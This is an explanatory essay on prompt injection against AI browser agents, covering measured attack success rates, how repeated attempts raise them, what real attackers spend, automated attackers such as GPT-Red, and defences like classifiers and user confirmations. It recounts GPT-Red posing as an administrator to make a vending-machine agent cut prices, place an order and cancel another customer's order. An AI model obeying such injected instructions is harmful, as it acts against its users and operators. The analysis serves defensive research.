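The new safeguards include better classifiers, which scan what Claude reads and flag likely injections. The safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 by more than four fifths, a larger reduction than the one from Sonnet to Opus. Anthropic gives no figure for either model without adversarial training, so the 8.0% could reflect good training, a more capable model or both.

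By 2026 there were more layers of defence. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan web content and warn Claude about suspicious text, and checks on Claude's actions before they run. With these in place, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its internal test. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. However, Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they are not a random sample, and it acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of its evaluations itself.

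### One attempt or many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this formula with Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% |
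|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker succeeds within a few attempts in the easy ones but can fail a hundred times in the hard ones. Even so, a model that stops 95% of single attempts fails in most scenarios against an attacker who makes a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse in the same comparison, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

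How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models resist attacks better when attackers get a moderate number of attempts. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts. Gray Swan may have used different attacks on GPT-6 Astra, so the results can't be compared to rank the two companies' models.

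For Astra's 0.21% failure rate per query, the formula gives 3% after 15 attempts and 19% after 100. Differences in difficulty would make the true figures lower, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. An attacker can also send the same text to many people instead of repeatedly targeting one. If 100,000 agents read a text that works 0.21% of the time, about 210 of them will obey it.

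### What real attackers spend

How much these numbers matter depends on how hard real attackers try. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that researchers had been studying the wrong kind of attacker. The team, which included people from Meta and Norton, cited plentiful evidence that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. One of their cases was a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors.

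*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. An outsider can't see such a detector's weights or query it freely, so the practical attack is a simple change made without knowing how the detector will respond. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial image services work less well than research papers report. Those papers commonly report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

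This is good evidence that most attacks are low-budget, but it has two weaknesses. A company sees the input an attacker sends but not the search that produced it, so it could easily overlook a careful attacker. Attackers also have little reason to run a long search while simple tricks still work, so a defence that stops the tricks may change what attackers do.

An attacker can also search extensively without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best, which is much like GCG without the gradient. TAP also needs no gradients, and it was the most successful attack on Gemini 2.5.

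Public evidence on AI agents is thin. Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting successful injections soon after ChatGPT Atlas came out, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. These were demonstrations rather than thefts, but they suggest that an early attacker wouldn't have needed a large budget. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. None of these sources reports how many queries a criminal used or how much money they spent.

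### When a long search becomes cheap

Resistance to low-budget attacks is valuable if most attackers give up quickly, but less so if a program can search for attacks. The GPT-Red experiments show how quickly programs are becoming able to do this. Wallace and colleagues tested several attackers against GPT-5.1 in the scenarios from the 2025 competition. GPT-5.5, a chat model not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack, and considerably better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

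OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, but customers can use the company's ordinary models, so an attacker may no longer need much skill or patience. Nor does the attacker have to practise on the real target. GPT-Red first attacked a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then the real agent. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Limits on queries to the real agent would have done little to stop an attack prepared on a simulation.

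Developers have some advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas could read the agent's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't, and few criminals could match the compute behind GPT-Red. OpenAI hopes to find each new attack before anyone else does and train against it. That could work against attackers who reuse known methods, but the published tests can't measure how often an outsider will find an attack that OpenAI's own attacker missed.

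For this reason the developers also try to limit what a successful injection can do. Atlas asks the user to confirm some important actions, which can prevent a theft even after the model has been fooled, if the user reads the request. Users can also run Atlas while logged out of their accounts. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.
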